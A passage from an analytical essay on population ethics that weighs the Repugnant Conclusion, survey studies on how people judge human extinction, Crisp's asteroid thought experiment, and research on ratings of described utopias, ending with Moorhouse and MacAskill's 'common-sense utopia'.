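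Torbjörn Tännsjö goes further and argues that even privileged people today have lives only just worth living. If so, Z would be a world much like ours, and we don't usually find our own world repugnant. This argument relies on a controversial claim about where the neutral level is. It also compares Z with our world rather than with A, and someone can find Z acceptable but still think A is better. In *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the repugnant conclusion*, Tännsjö also objects to terms like "repugnant" and "sadistic" because they prejudice readers against a conclusion before readers have thought about it.

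Even a judge who understands the neutral level still has to guess what the lives in Z are like. A life at +2 could be a long run of mild contentment, or great joys almost cancelled out by great sorrows. *Mediocre masses are not what's repugnant*, a LessWrong post, describes a variation on the case that reverses the usual intuition. The post suggests that people may react less to the overall quality of a life than to its best moments, and that Z depresses them because it removes any hope of such moments. If so, their verdict depends on whether they imagine lives in Z as having such moments, which the description "barely worth living" doesn't specify.

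### Whether it survives without large numbers

Pummer replies to Broome by granting that nobody can picture billions of anything. He compares two years of excruciating torture with an enormous number of mild, minute-long hangnail pains, each felt by a different person. Many people think no number of hangnails could be worse than the torture. Pummer says most of his argument also applies to the Repugnant Conclusion.

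Pummer starts with quantities that people can picture. A year of hangnail pain contains about 525,000 one-minute pains. Two years of torture seem worse than four years of those pains, and worse than eight, 16, 32, 64 or 128 years of them. Pummer argues that if some larger number would change the mind of a person who could picture it, that person's confidence should start to fall as the numbers rise towards it. Many people's confidence doesn't fall. He concludes that they would probably judge the torture worse even if they could picture any number of hangnail pains, and that this gives them a reason to believe it is worse.

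The argument assumes that confidence responds to quantity, but a scope-insensitive person would also report the same confidence at every step, whatever the truth was. And if the turning point were a billion years of hangnail pain, 128 years would be so far short of it that any loss of confidence could be too slight to notice.

Pummer considers an argument in the opposite direction. Suppose that 10,000 hangnail pains are worse than one second of torture. If 20,000 are worse than two seconds, and so on at the same rate, then about 630 billion are worse than two years of torture. He answers that many people lose confidence in this comparison once the torture lasts for minutes or hours. That is probably true, but people who stay confident still have good reason to accept the argument's conclusion. Pummer accepts this and addresses his own argument only to people who share his intuitions.

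The Repugnant Conclusion is easier to test than the hangnails, because it also has versions with small numbers. Ten people at +100 have a total welfare of 1,000, while 1,100 people at +1, about as many as in a large school, have 1,100. The total view therefore ranks the 1,100 barely good lives above the ten blissful ones. Anyone who finds this as hard to accept as the original can't attribute that to the difficulty of picturing billions of people. Jacobsson (2019), in *The Repugnant Conclusion and intuitions about large number cases*, suggests that Broome might struggle to defend the total view against such versions.

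Study 3c supports the same conclusion. Participants already preferred 1,000 people at +100 to 100,000 people at +50, and 100,000 people would fit in a very large stadium. Raising the larger population to a billion made almost no difference. The researchers had also excluded anyone who misunderstood level 0, the neutral level, and a life at +50 is well above barely worth living. So neither vast numbers nor a misunderstanding of the neutral level can fully explain why people resist trading quality for quantity. But these participants had only a mild preference, which moved to between 3.28 and 3.55 among those who reflected. Philosophers who call the Repugnant Conclusion obviously false hold a much stronger view, and nobody in Study 3c judged lives at +1.

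Mogensen (2022), in *Against Large Number Scepticism*, also finds the case against these intuitions unconvincing. He replies to Broome and Huemer and considers what research on scope insensitivity does and doesn't show.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Our intuitive grasp of the repugnant conclusion*, defends a different version of the sceptical argument. According to Jacobsson, Gustafsson thinks the problem is extreme trade-offs, which can also occur in small populations, rather than large numbers in themselves. Such a trade-off could mislead someone who can imagine how good a life is only to within five points. An error of that size hardly matters for a life at +100, but they might picture a life at +1 as anything from −4 to +6. If they picture it as −4, multiplying by 1,100 makes a slightly good population seem very bad.

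Jacobsson objects that Gustafsson also has to explain why people's judgements lean so consistently in one direction. If the only problem were blurred perception, some people should overrate lives at +1 as much as others underrate them, and we would expect many people to be enthusiastic about Z. A tendency to picture barely good lives as bad would explain the pattern better, but that is the earlier claim about misunderstanding again, and it accounts for only some of the evidence.

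### Claims that cannot all be true

Four claims each seem plausible to many people: (1) A+ is better than A; (2) Z is better than A+; (3) if one world is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third; and (4) Z is not better than A. The first three contradict the fourth, so at least one of the four must be false.

At most three of the four claims can be true, so a consistent person's probabilities for them can't add up to more than 3 or average more than 75%. Someone who feels 95% sure of each claim is overconfident about at least one of them, even if they have never misread a word or made a mistake about a number.

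The impossibility theorems mentioned earlier are more general results of this kind. In one published in 2000, Gustaf Arrhenius showed that if a ranking of populations by welfare meets three reasonable conditions, it has at least one of three counterintuitive implications, including the Repugnant Conclusion and the Sadistic Conclusion. The three conditions and the denials of the three implications are therefore six claims that can't all be true, so a consistent person's average confidence in them can be at most five sixths, or about 83%.

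The theorems show that at least one claim that seems obvious to many people is false, but not which one. Seeming obviously true is therefore not enough to establish a claim. The theorems don't show that all such intuitions are worthless, because five of Arrhenius's six claims could still be true. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, describe formal proofs that nobody can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without rejecting something else. Those proofs are equally compatible with accepting it. Wolf (2004), in *O Repugnance, Where Is Thy Sting?*, says that every theory about choosing populations has seriously counterintuitive implications.

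Variable-value views are an attempt at compromise. On these views, an extra happy person adds a lot of value to a small population and very little to a huge one, which is roughly how participants in Study 3a seemed to think. This avoids Parfit's conclusion. But in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, Spears and Stefánsson (2021) combined these views with plausible estimates of how many people will ever live and how well, and with some very weak assumptions about when adding happy people is good. They found that the views then lead to other conclusions that should seem just as repugnant to anyone who rejects the total view because of Parfit's conclusion.

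In 2021, Stéphane Zuber and 28 other philosophers, economists and demographers published a joint statement on the Repugnant Conclusion. They agreed that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion, and that avoiding it should no longer be the central goal of research in population ethics. They disagreed about whether the conclusion is true, and did not claim that it is. They also didn't dismiss people's intuitions against it, so a philosopher could sign the statement and still regard the conclusion as a serious, though not decisive, objection to the total view. The signatories were not a random sample of experts. They included Broome, Tännsjö, Gustafsson and Spears, who had their own reasons to doubt that the intuition should be decisive.

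## Comparing extinction with a good future

Participants in the last section always chose between civilisations with people in them. When one option is that nobody exists, a judge also has to decide how much is lost if a good future never happens. Derek Parfit asked readers of *Reasons and Persons* to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. He thought the step from 99% to 100% was a greater loss than the step from peace to 99%, and predicted that most people would disagree.

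*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested his prediction on about 2,500 people in Britain and the US. The researchers replaced the wars with unspecified catastrophes, and lowered the 99% to 80% to make humanity's recovery more plausible.

### What the second question measures

Participants first ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. This ranking does little to distinguish people who care mainly about the deaths from people who care mainly about the lost future, because both will put no catastrophe first and extinction last. The researchers therefore also asked whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying.

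If there are 8 billion people, the first step kills 6.4 billion and the second kills the other 1.6 billion. Someone who counts only deaths will judge the first step four times as bad. The second step can be worse only if something else is lost with the last 1.6 billion people, such as everyone who would have lived after them, and that loss is at least as bad as 4.8 billion deaths. In Parfit's version, the loss would have to be at least as bad as 7.84 billion deaths, so the change to 80% made it easier to choose the second step.

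We can therefore use the question to identify people who give the lost future a lot of weight, but not people who give it none. Someone who thinks the loss is as bad as 3 billion deaths will still choose the first step. Someone who expects a catastrophe killing 80% to end civilisation for good may also choose it, since the plain question doesn't mention recovery. We also can't infer from the answers what risk of extinction a person would accept for a chance of the best possible future.

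The researchers say that people who chose the second step found extinction "uniquely bad". They tested five versions of the question, giving each participant only one:

- The plain version described the three outcomes in a sentence each.
- The zebra version was the same, except that the catastrophe killed 80% or 100% of the world's zebras.
- In the sterility version, the catastrophe left 80% or 100% of people unable to have children but killed nobody.
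- The reminder version asked participants to consider the long-term consequences, and pointed out that humanity could recover from the loss of 80% but not of 100%.
- In the utopian version, humanity went on to a very long future "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or sadness, unless everyone died.

Students at Oxford answered only the plain and utopian versions, as did 71 people who said that reducing existential risk was their most important cause. The researchers recruited these 71 people through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups devoted to reducing that risk.

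| Version | Britain | US | Oxford students | Risk reducers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopian | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit's prediction was right for the plain version. All the other versions raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad, although the increase for sterility in the US was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.059).

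These percentages include only people who ranked "no catastrophe" first and extinction last, because the researchers asked only them the second question. In Britain, this excluded 17% of those who saw the plain version and 22% of those who saw the reminder. If we count the excluded people as not finding extinction uniquely bad, the British figures for the plain, reminder and utopian versions fall to 19%, 39% and 67%, but the pattern is the same.

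### Facts or steering

One explanation for the changes is that the longer versions supplied relevant facts. Anyone who thinks the lost future matters needs to know how long and how good it would be, and the plain version leaves out both. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that people expected the future to be about as good as the present. Those who expected a better future tended to think extinction was worse (a correlation of 0.51). A person could choose the first step for an ordinary future and the second for a utopia without being inconsistent.

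The other explanation is that the added text steered people. In an Effective Altruism Forum thread on *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a commenter writing for The Unjournal compares the utopian version to leading a witness and asks whether participants were offered any reasonable alternative. The commenter concedes that the result at least shows people aren't extremely resistant to the argument.

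The reminder is more open to this objection than the utopian version because it told participants, partly in bold type, what to think about, while no version told them to remember the victims. The utopian version changed the outcomes without giving such an instruction. However, it also said that all human knowledge and culture would be lost forever, which is equally true of extinction in the plain version.

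A description of a long and miserable future would have helped to separate the explanations. If any mention of the future pushes people towards the second step, this description should too, but if people respond to the facts, it should push them the other way. The closest available comparison is between the reminder and the utopian version. Both draw attention to the long term, but only the utopian version describes a wonderful future, and it added about 27 points in both countries. This is reasonable evidence that people respond to how good the future is, though the utopian text was also more emotive.

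The zebra and sterility versions contain no argument, so they can't have steered anyone in the same way. The researchers think they worked by making participants feel less strongly about the immediate victims. The zebra result could also arise because people care about the species more than about each zebra and feel differently about human beings. The sterility version avoids this problem, but its effect was large only in Britain.

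Failure to consider the future doesn't explain all the answers either. Even after an explicit reminder that extinction means no future for humanity, half the British participants and 61% of the Americans still thought the first step was worse. Some of them may agree with Narveson that creating happy people is neutral.

In a blog post about the experiments, Schubert (2019) says that the plain judgement "wasn't particularly stable". Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, we can infer that roughly a quarter of the British participants would have answered differently with the reminder. Much of the reminder already followed from the plain version, since a catastrophe that kills everyone leaves nobody to have a future. People who change their judgement when someone points this out hadn't fully taken in the description. We can't tell whether they would keep the new judgement a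 week later.

The people who already worried about existential risk barely needed the extra text, which fits the idea that the text supplies a consideration other people overlook. But the researchers chose this group for its commitment to preventing extinction, so its near-unanimity isn't evidence that the commitment is correct.

### How the public ranks preventing extinction

People can think extinction is bad without putting its prevention first. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed people in the US and China between 2022 and 2024. In one US sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. But when 251 people in another US sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law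 and order, and ahead of only transportation and car crashes.

Participants disagreed a lot about where to rank extinction, which the average doesn't show. The standard deviation of its ranks was 2.73, compared with the 2.29 we would expect if people had ranked it at random. Many participants must therefore have put it near the top or bottom.

People ranked preventing extinction low even though they thought extinction could happen. The median American estimated a 5% chance of it this century, and the median Chinese participant 15%. When asked how high the chance would have to be for prevention to become the top priority, the median American said 30% and the median Chinese participant 40%.

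The researchers tried to change these priorities in two experiments. In the first, with 1,000 Americans, half the participants first said how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, which is still far too high for someone who sets priorities by the expected number of deaths. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city, so even if such a person put the city first only when everyone there was certain to die, they should put the world first at a 0.0125% chance of extinction.

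In the second experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the chance of a disaster by the harm it would do. The training didn't change their thresholds, and it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%. Neither experiment changed how much priority people gave to extinction over other issues.

The control groups in Coleman and colleagues' experiments give some reason to doubt their suggestion that priorities may be relatively fixed. On a scale from −3 (strongly prioritise another issue) to +3 (strongly prioritise extinction), the control group averaged +0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second. The first group had just considered a scenario in which the whole world's population dies, and the second had been asked to estimate how likely extinction was. The samples were different, but such a large gap suggests that the preceding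 questions affect the answer.

Ratings can be stable when the question stays the same. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed about 5,600 US adults on ten causes in early 2025 and found almost the same average ratings as in 2024. The survey didn't ask about extinction itself, but it included nuclear weapons. Respondents rated them the fourth most important issue, at 8.3 out of 10. A second group, asked which causes donors should support, put them joint last with risks from AI. People may doubt that a donation could do much about nuclear weapons, which would make both answers reasonable.

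### Spreading to other stars

People who care about humanity's future might value the number of future people or the survival of something they belong to. A survey of 403 college-educated Americans suggests that the second matters more to them. The survey was part of the research for William MacAskill's book on longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority.

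Respondents read two passages. The first argued that future generations matter as much as the present one and that we neglect them. The second argued that a larger population is better, all else equal, and that humanity should eventually settle other solar systems. Respondents then rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They tended to hope that humanity would spread to other solar systems (4.71). But when they chose between two equally happy civilisations lasting a million years, one with 1 billion people per generation and the other with 10 billion, they leaned towards the smaller (3.56, where 4 is neutral).

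The reasons they gave fit this contrast. Of the 75 respondents who strongly favoured settling space, 35 mentioned discovery, excitement or human potential and 28 mentioned survival, while only one said more people would get to exist. Among the 74 who strongly preferred the smaller civilisation, the most common reasons were resources and crowding, although the question ruled out overpopulation and shortages. Objections to crowding don't easily explain why another 125 respondents were indifferent.

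Readers of the results criticised the passages because people tend to agree with positive-sounding statements, and these respondents had just read arguments for the statements they were rating. One critic said that the survey shows only what people accept, perhaps temporarily, after reading two articles in favour of longtermism, and suggested comparing the respondents with a group that had read nothing. The survey's author accepted the concern about wording but thought the order of the results would not change.

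That is plausible for the contrast between space and population. The second passage argued for both, so if it pushed respondents towards agreement, it should have raised support for the larger population too. But their hopes of settling space may well be inflated. The two questions also use different scales, so the gap between 4.71 and 3.56 doesn't measure how much more people care about one than the other.

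Respondents also agreed strongly that people in the distant future matter as much as people alive today (5.79). Someone can think future people's pain will matter as much as ours and still see no loss if those people never exist, so this need not conflict with the extinction experiments, although one commenter in the thread about them thought it seemed to. Agreement was also much weaker (4.25) when helping future generations meant a tax increase of five percentage points.

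Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, in *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, tested more directly whether people value survival for its own sake. Participants compared a humanity of a million people at a time lasting 300,000 years with one of a billion at a time lasting 300 years. They preferred the longer-lasting humanity, although the total number of people and their happiness were the same in both. The researchers infer that people value humanity's continued existence in addition to welfare. However, participants in Study 3a disliked populations in the billions, so some people may have chosen the longer future because it was less crowded.

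### The asteroid

In all this research, extinction means the end of human beings. Roger Crisp's *Pessimism about the Future* considers the end of all sentient life on Earth. In his thought experiment, you can deflect a huge asteroid that would otherwise instantly kill every sentient creature and release gases that prevent sentient life from evolving again. According to a column from the Mises Institute, most of us would think you obviously should deflect it.

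Crisp points out that if this verdict is about what is best overall, it assumes that the experiences the asteroid would prevent are good on balance. Those experiences include the pleasures of billions of people, but also terminal illness, torture and whatever most animals feel. Suppose that 8 billion people have an average welfare of +20 and 1,000 billion wild animals have an average of −0.5. The people add 160 billion and the animals subtract 500 billion, so the total is negative. If the animals' average were −0.1, the total would be positive. Few people who want to deflect the asteroid have an estimate precise enough to tell these cases apart. The verdict is even harder to justify if three-quarters of lives must be happy before a world is worth having, as participants in Study 1a thought.

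Philosophers can overlook the question too. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* objects that MacAskill discusses population ethics without asking whether any goods can outweigh extreme suffering.

In *Would Extinction be so Bad?*, a popular version of the argument, Crisp (2021) borrows a test from the philosopher C. I. Lewis, in which you judge an outcome by imagining that you live through all the experiences in it. Crisp says that if God offered him every pleasure and pain still to come, he wouldn't accept. The test makes people consider the bad experiences as well as the good ones, but nobody can imagine even a thousand lives in sequence. It may also make us neglect the difference between one being suffering for a billion years and many beings each suffering briefly.

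Uncertainty about the balance supports agnosticism rather than the view that the asteroid would be a good thing. Crisp calls the second view pessimism, and defends it by claiming that it is as reasonable to believe as to deny that no amount of happiness can make up for one hour of torture by electric shock. Since the future will contain many such hours, anyone who believes this should conclude that the asteroid's impact would be better overall. Because the claim is about a single hour, the argument doesn't depend on picturing vast numbers. Crisp claims only that pessimism is no less reasonable than the alternatives, not that it is true.

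Crisp considers two objections. The first involves a series of hours, from one with a painful hangnail to one of torture, each very slightly worse than the last. Somewhere in the series, a tiny increase in voltage must turn a pain that enough happiness could outweigh into one that no amount of happiness could. Crisp replies that we can know a smooth-headed man is bald without knowing how many hairs make the difference. But little depends on exactly where baldness begins, whereas on his view a slightly higher voltage could cancel the value of a trillion happy lives.

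The second objection divides the hour into 3,600 seconds scattered through an enormously long and happy life. Refusing that life to avoid an occasional second of agony seems a mistake. Crisp answers that the seconds add up to the same hour, and that much of what makes torture so bad, such as dread and humiliation, exists only over longer stretches. The second answer weakens the first, because if dread matters that much, the scattered seconds are not as bad as the hour.

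Crisp also suspects that status quo bias makes us want to deflect the asteroid. He asks whether you would prevent a new world from existing if it would contain billions of excruciating lives and billions of excellent ones. Someone who would prevent it should perhaps be more willing to let the asteroid hit. An important difference is that the asteroid would kill billions of people who want to go on living, whereas preventing the new world would kill nobody.

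People who have never been tortured may underestimate how bad it is, and those who have may not remember it accurately. Crisp quotes the nineteenth-century writer Harriet Martineau, who had a painful tumour and found that once the pain stopped, she could recall that it had happened but not what it was like. This is an equally good reason to distrust quick judgements that happiness outweighs agony and quick judgements that nothing could outweigh it.

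Someone can argue for deflecting the asteroid without showing that the balance is positive now. Parfit argued that sentient life may last for billions of years and that our descendants may eliminate suffering. If the balance is −10 a year for the next thousand years and +1 a year for the following billion, a loss of 10,000 is followed by a gain of a billion. If the balance never improves, later generations can reconsider with better knowledge, but nobody can undo the impact. Not knowing the balance is therefore a reason to deflect the asteroid, provided that things are at least as likely to get much better as much worse, and that later decision-makers will care about the beings who suffer most.

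This reply is strong against an agnostic, but it won't persuade someone who believes that nothing can make up for an hour of torture, since the first thousand years would contain far more than an hour of it. That person must also say that the asteroid would be better than a future with one hour of torture and then a billion years in which every creature is happy. That is a lot to accept because of an intuition about how bad the hour would be.

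## Rating descriptions of utopia

Participants who saw the utopian version of the extinction question were told that the future would be better than today in every conceivable way, so they didn't have to judge this for themselves. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky describes trying to find descriptions of utopia that would appeal to people on their own merits. He collected the most appealing visions he found in existing writings and added some of his own. Several hundred people recruited through Positly, an online service, rated the descriptions on a 5-point scale, and none averaged as high as 4.

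Single properties of a utopia were rated much higher. Karnofsky reports in *Visualizing Utopia* that "No one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" all averaged 4.5 or more.

This survey was informal and not peer reviewed. Karnofsky's posts don't give the exact number of respondents, the wording of the questions or the scores of most descriptions, though he links to a paper with his results. If several hundred people rated each item, chance is unlikely to explain a gap of half a point, but a difference in the questions might. People may have given "no one goes hungry" a 5 because they agreed that an ideal society would have no hunger, and given a full description a 3 because they wouldn't want to live there.

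### One change or a whole world

The two results are compatible even if the questions were the same. If people could give only whole marks, an average of 4.5 means that at least half of them gave a 5. But they were probably imagining today's world with one thing removed. Karnofsky gives his own example, a world exactly like ours except that cancer doesn't exist. That world is hard to object to because the reader keeps everything else they like. A full description changes much of the world at once, and the reader has to judge all the changes together.

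High ratings for individual properties are therefore a poor guide to how people would judge a whole future that has them. An empty planet has no hunger, violence or discrimination. Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* describes a rich and peaceful society where the state breeds and raises all children, and most readers consider that society a dystopia. A respondent who gave "there is no violent conflict" a 5 hasn't endorsed either world, and probably wasn't thinking of them.

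### What the last sentence adds

The description that scored best was about freedom. In it, people can do whatever they want as long as they don't interfere with anyone else's life. They can buy and sell anything, and choose their own activities and their children's education. Technology has made everyone rich enough to afford whatever they want. According to the last sentence, everyone "feels happy, wealthy, and fulfilled, with strong friendships and daily activities that they enjoy".

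Karnofsky also tested a version without this ending. A reader who commented on the results online says that it came third. That suggests the ending helped, but it doesn't show how much, because first and third place could be a twentieth of a point apart or half a point. If each respondent rated only a few of the descriptions, the order of the top three could be due to chance. The commenter also says that the shorter version didn't mention wealth. If so, it lacked both the cheerful ending and the statement that everyone can afford what they want, and the missing statement could explain the difference in rank. The commenter suspects that people value freedom partly because they assume they will have the means to use it, and notes that the other descriptions in the top five all stressed plenty.

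If the ending did raise the rating, whether that was sensible depends on whether respondents learned something about the world or were told what to think of it. We can check by asking which worlds the sentence rules out. Freedom and wealth are compatible with widespread loneliness, or with parents who choose a terrible education for their children. A judge who learns that everybody is happy and has close friends can exclude those cases, and has good reason to give a higher rating. But "better than today in every conceivable way" excludes only what the judge already thinks is worse. Two judges with opposite values could both accept that description while picturing opposite worlds, and their high ratings would only repeat what they had read.

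Most of Karnofsky's sentence is information by this test, because in principle someone could ask the inhabitants how they feel. "Fulfilled" is less clear, since a judge may have to decide what a fulfilling life is before applying the word. On a hedonist view, though, the sentence covers nearly everything that matters, and the details about markets and schools matter only as causes of happiness. A respondent who holds that view and accepts the sentence should give a 5, whatever else the description contains.

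The average stayed below 4, so many respondents either cared about something besides happiness or didn't believe the sentence. Disbelief would be understandable, because the description doesn't explain how a society where people can sell anything would also be one where everybody has strong friendships. Someone who thinks unrestricted markets damage friendships may have rated the lonelier society they expected, much as people may refuse to believe that a man in chronic pain could be an 8 out of 10.

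Adding the same sentence to every description, saying that everyone in the society is happy, would help to separate these possibilities. Karnofsky's utopia centred on government "performed horribly" even though most respondents identified with the political left. If it still rated badly with that sentence added, respondents must either care how a society produces happiness or doubt that this one could.

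### Why details put people off

Karnofsky thinks the trouble is with describing a utopia, not with the idea of one. His main example is *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a planned community. Its members work four hours a day on average, may choose a new workplace each day, and spend the rest of their time on art, music, chess or tennis. Karnofsky thinks nearly every sentence in a summary of the book describes an improvement on life today, yet when he pictures the place he sees fake smiles and feels a vague pressure not to complain. He likes the summary less as it adds specifics, such as raising children collectively and making it taboo to thank anyone personally.

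He gives three reasons for this reaction. First, utopias sound dull because they remove conflict, and people get much of the meaning in their lives from overcoming difficulties. Friends bond by getting through hard times together, and a lot of humour is at someone's expense. Second, utopias sound homogeneous because a writer describing daily life has to pick a particular way of living, which will appeal to only a fraction of readers. When readers imagine everyone living that way, the world starts to seem totalitarian. Third, utopias sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they couldn't list, and an invented world can't include them all.

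An abstract description avoids much of this. If it says only that people are free to choose, readers can assume they will keep whatever they like about their own lives. The freedom description works this way, and Karnofsky compares it to the "framework for utopia" in Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, in which people form voluntary communities and may leave to start their own. But nobody can picture the future it describes, so the description doesn't move anyone very much.

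The survey fits this account, since the highest-rated description was abstract and still fell short of a 4. But it doesn't test the account, because the descriptions differed in subject, politics and style as well as in detail. A better test would be to describe one world in 50, 200 and 1,000 words and ask respondents how dull, uniform and strange each version seemed. The survey may also just have used weak descriptions. Most of those Karnofsky found were very old and didn't appeal to him, so a description by a better writer might have scored above 4.

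Even if he is right, people's dislike of detailed utopias may not be an error. Karnofsky points out that an accurate description of today's world would probably have horrified most people living 1,000 years ago, though he thinks our world is much better than theirs. He adds that someone who lived through the changes one at a time might have felt comfortable with them. This is a good reason not to treat a first reaction of horror as decisive. But people can also get used to changes for the worse, and Huxley's characters are comfortable too. Our confidence that we have improved on the Middle Ages may partly come from the same attachment to the status quo that affects answers about the experience machine.

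Karnofsky proposes a world where everyone starts in a waiting room with four doors. One leads to today's world without disease, hunger, violence, racism or sexism, and another to constant pleasure. The other two lead to societies devoted to art, games and science, one of them calmer and less jealous than the other. People choose how and when they will reconsider, and anyone can design a further world and add it to the list. He finds this fairly satisfying, although none of the four worlds satisfies him alone. He reports no ratings for it in his posts. People who dislike uniformity would probably rate it well, but those who care how others live would probably rate it lower. Someone who wants an end to economic inequality wants it for everybody, and may not be content with a door to one equal society among many unequal ones.

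### Disagreement that adds up

People can give a description of utopia a low overall rating even if they have no difficulty imagining it. If a description has ten features, 90% of people accept each one, and objections to different features are independent, then about 35% of people (0.9^10) accept all ten. With twenty features, about 12% accept them all.

People could also give scores close to Karnofsky's without finding the world dull or alien, and without making a mistake. Suppose a description has ten features and one person in ten rejects each feature. If people start at 5 and take off a point for each feature they reject, each feature rated alone will average 4.9. The whole description will average about 4, because each person rejects one feature on average.

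The independence assumption matters a lot, though. If the same 10% of people object to every feature, 90% accept the whole description, but if a different 10% objects to each feature, nobody accepts it. Real objections are probably somewhere in between, since a person who dislikes open markets is also likely to dislike private schools.

We could test this explanation against Karnofsky's by asking people to rate each feature of a utopia separately and then the whole. If disagreement is the cause, people who rate the whole low should be able to point to the features they reject, and should like it more once those are removed. If Karnofsky is right, some people will approve of every feature and still dislike the whole, as he nearly did with *Walden Two*.

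A less flattering explanation is that the high ratings are wrong. Karnofsky's *Utopia links* quotes an essay from the blog Overcoming Bias, which claims that people's allegiance to ideals such as peace and justice is "paper thin". According to the essay, people say what makes them look good when they think in the abstract, but they reveal what they really want when they think about something close at hand. They want conflict, among other things, because they expect to win and rise above others. On this account, the respondents who gave "there is no violent conflict" a 5 were trying to look good, and their reactions to a detailed picture of a peaceful world were more honest.

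This may explain some of the enthusiasm for peace and equality. It is a much less plausible explanation of support for ending hunger, because few people secretly want strangers to starve. People with little interest in a peaceful community may want rivalry in sport or at work, which doesn't require violence, so their lack of interest doesn't show that they want to fight. Karnofsky's two societies of art and games both keep competition, and the less serene one also keeps much of today's jealousy and disappointment.

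Respondents might also distrust anything presented as a utopia. Karnofsky met this attitude at the annual conference of the Society for Utopian Studies, where people often used "utopian" to mean naive, and one person associated the word with totalitarianism. But most people don't seem to share this distrust. In *Utopianism and Politics*, Fernando, Jacobs and colleagues analysed seven sets of survey data collected from 1,413 people in the US and Australia between 2015 and 2023. Respondents rated statements such as "Dreaming about an ideal society could be dangerous" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In all seven sets, the average rating was below the midpoint of 4 for these negative statements and above it for positive statements about imagining ideal societies. People mostly like the idea of an ideal society, so when they object to a description of one, they are more likely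 to be objecting to that particular society.

### Whose utopia the average describes

Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2022), in *Profiles of an Ideal Society*, studied what ordinary people in Australia, China, the UK and the US wanted an ideal society to be like. In all four countries, most of the people sampled favoured one of four visions, which the researchers called Modern Green, Primitivist, Futurist and Religious. How common each vision was varied from country to country.

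The study recorded the visions people favoured, not how they rated other people's visions, so it doesn't show how a futurist would rate a religious utopia. It does suggest why single properties are popular. Someone who hopes for a religious society and someone who hopes for a futurist one can agree that nobody should go hungry, but a full description can match only one of their hopes.

Suppose a panel has equal numbers of people holding each of the four visions, and everyone gives their own a 5 and the other three a 2. Each description then averages 2.75. A researcher who saw only the averages might conclude that no utopia appeals to anybody, even though every panel member gave one of them full marks. A bland compromise that everyone gave a 3 would beat all four. Since the mix of visions varies by place, the same description could win in one country and lose in another even if everyone understood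 it correctly.

Karnofsky's finding that no description reached an average of 4 is open to the same doubt. An average of 3.6 could mean that 60% of respondents gave a 4 and the rest gave a 3. It could also mean that 65% found the world ideal and gave it a 5, while 35% strongly disliked it and gave it a 1. Without the individual ratings, we can't tell whether his respondents were lukewarm or divided.

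The politics of a panel can distort its average too. In the US data on utopian thinking, people at both ends of the political spectrum were somewhat more inclined to imagine ideal societies than people in the centre. In Australia, the tendency was stronger on the left, though a pattern more like the American one seemed to be emerging. The researchers measured how much people think about ideal societies, not which ones they want. If people who enjoy thinking about ideal societies are more likely to volunteer for a survey about utopias, an American panel would overrepresent the two ends of the spectrum, whose ideals are probably furthest apart.

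A larger problem is that online panels can lean heavily to one side politically. In the Australian sample from May 2022, 62% of the 399 participants placed themselves left of centre and 12% right of centre. If people on the left rated a description 4.5, people in the centre 3.5 and people on the right 2, it would average 3.9 in that sample and 3.3 in one with equal numbers from each group. The sample from August 2023 contained nobody who called themselves very right-wing, so reweighting its answers could not show how such people would rate a description.

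## Common-sense utopia: a whole future in one paragraph

Karnofsky wanted to know how appealing people find descriptions of utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask a different question in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay published by the research organisation Forethought. They describe a future in a single paragraph, call it "common-sense utopia", and ask whether such an appealing future would also be close to the best one possible.

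In this future, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or elsewhere as they prefer, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and can choose among many groups and cultures. Science advances without endangering anyone, bargaining has replaced war, and nature on Earth has recovered. Nobody suffers unnecessarily, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little.

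The paragraph specifies details that "No one suffers and people are generally satisfied with their lives" left open, such as the number of people and whether animals count. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a future could fit the paragraph and please everyone living in it, yet miss most of the value it might have had. Someone who holds what they call "easygoing liberalism" would say that this future achieves most of what any future could, because people are rich and free, and it doesn't much matter what they choose to do.

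### Flaws that fit the description

Part of their case comes from history. Since the start of farming, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or brutal punishments, and often even the victims didn't see these practices as wrong. An ancient Athenian could have called his city free and prosperous without thinking of its slaves. People with many different moral outlooks also see a catastrophe in the present. An opponent of abortion points to over 70 million abortions a year, and a cosmopolitan points to the millions of children who die of preventable diseases. These outlooks can't all be right, but if any of them is, a great many people are living through a moral catastrophe without recognising it.

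Moorhouse and MacAskill then list mistakes that a rich and free society could still make. One is to stay small. The utopia has a hundred billion people, but our descendants could reach or affect about 20 billion galaxies. On the total view, if the other galaxies would otherwise contain nothing of value, an ideal society filling the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. A utopia around a single star would achieve far less. The paragraph describing the utopia gives its population, so a reader who misses this flaw either doesn't know or doesn't care how large the population could have been.

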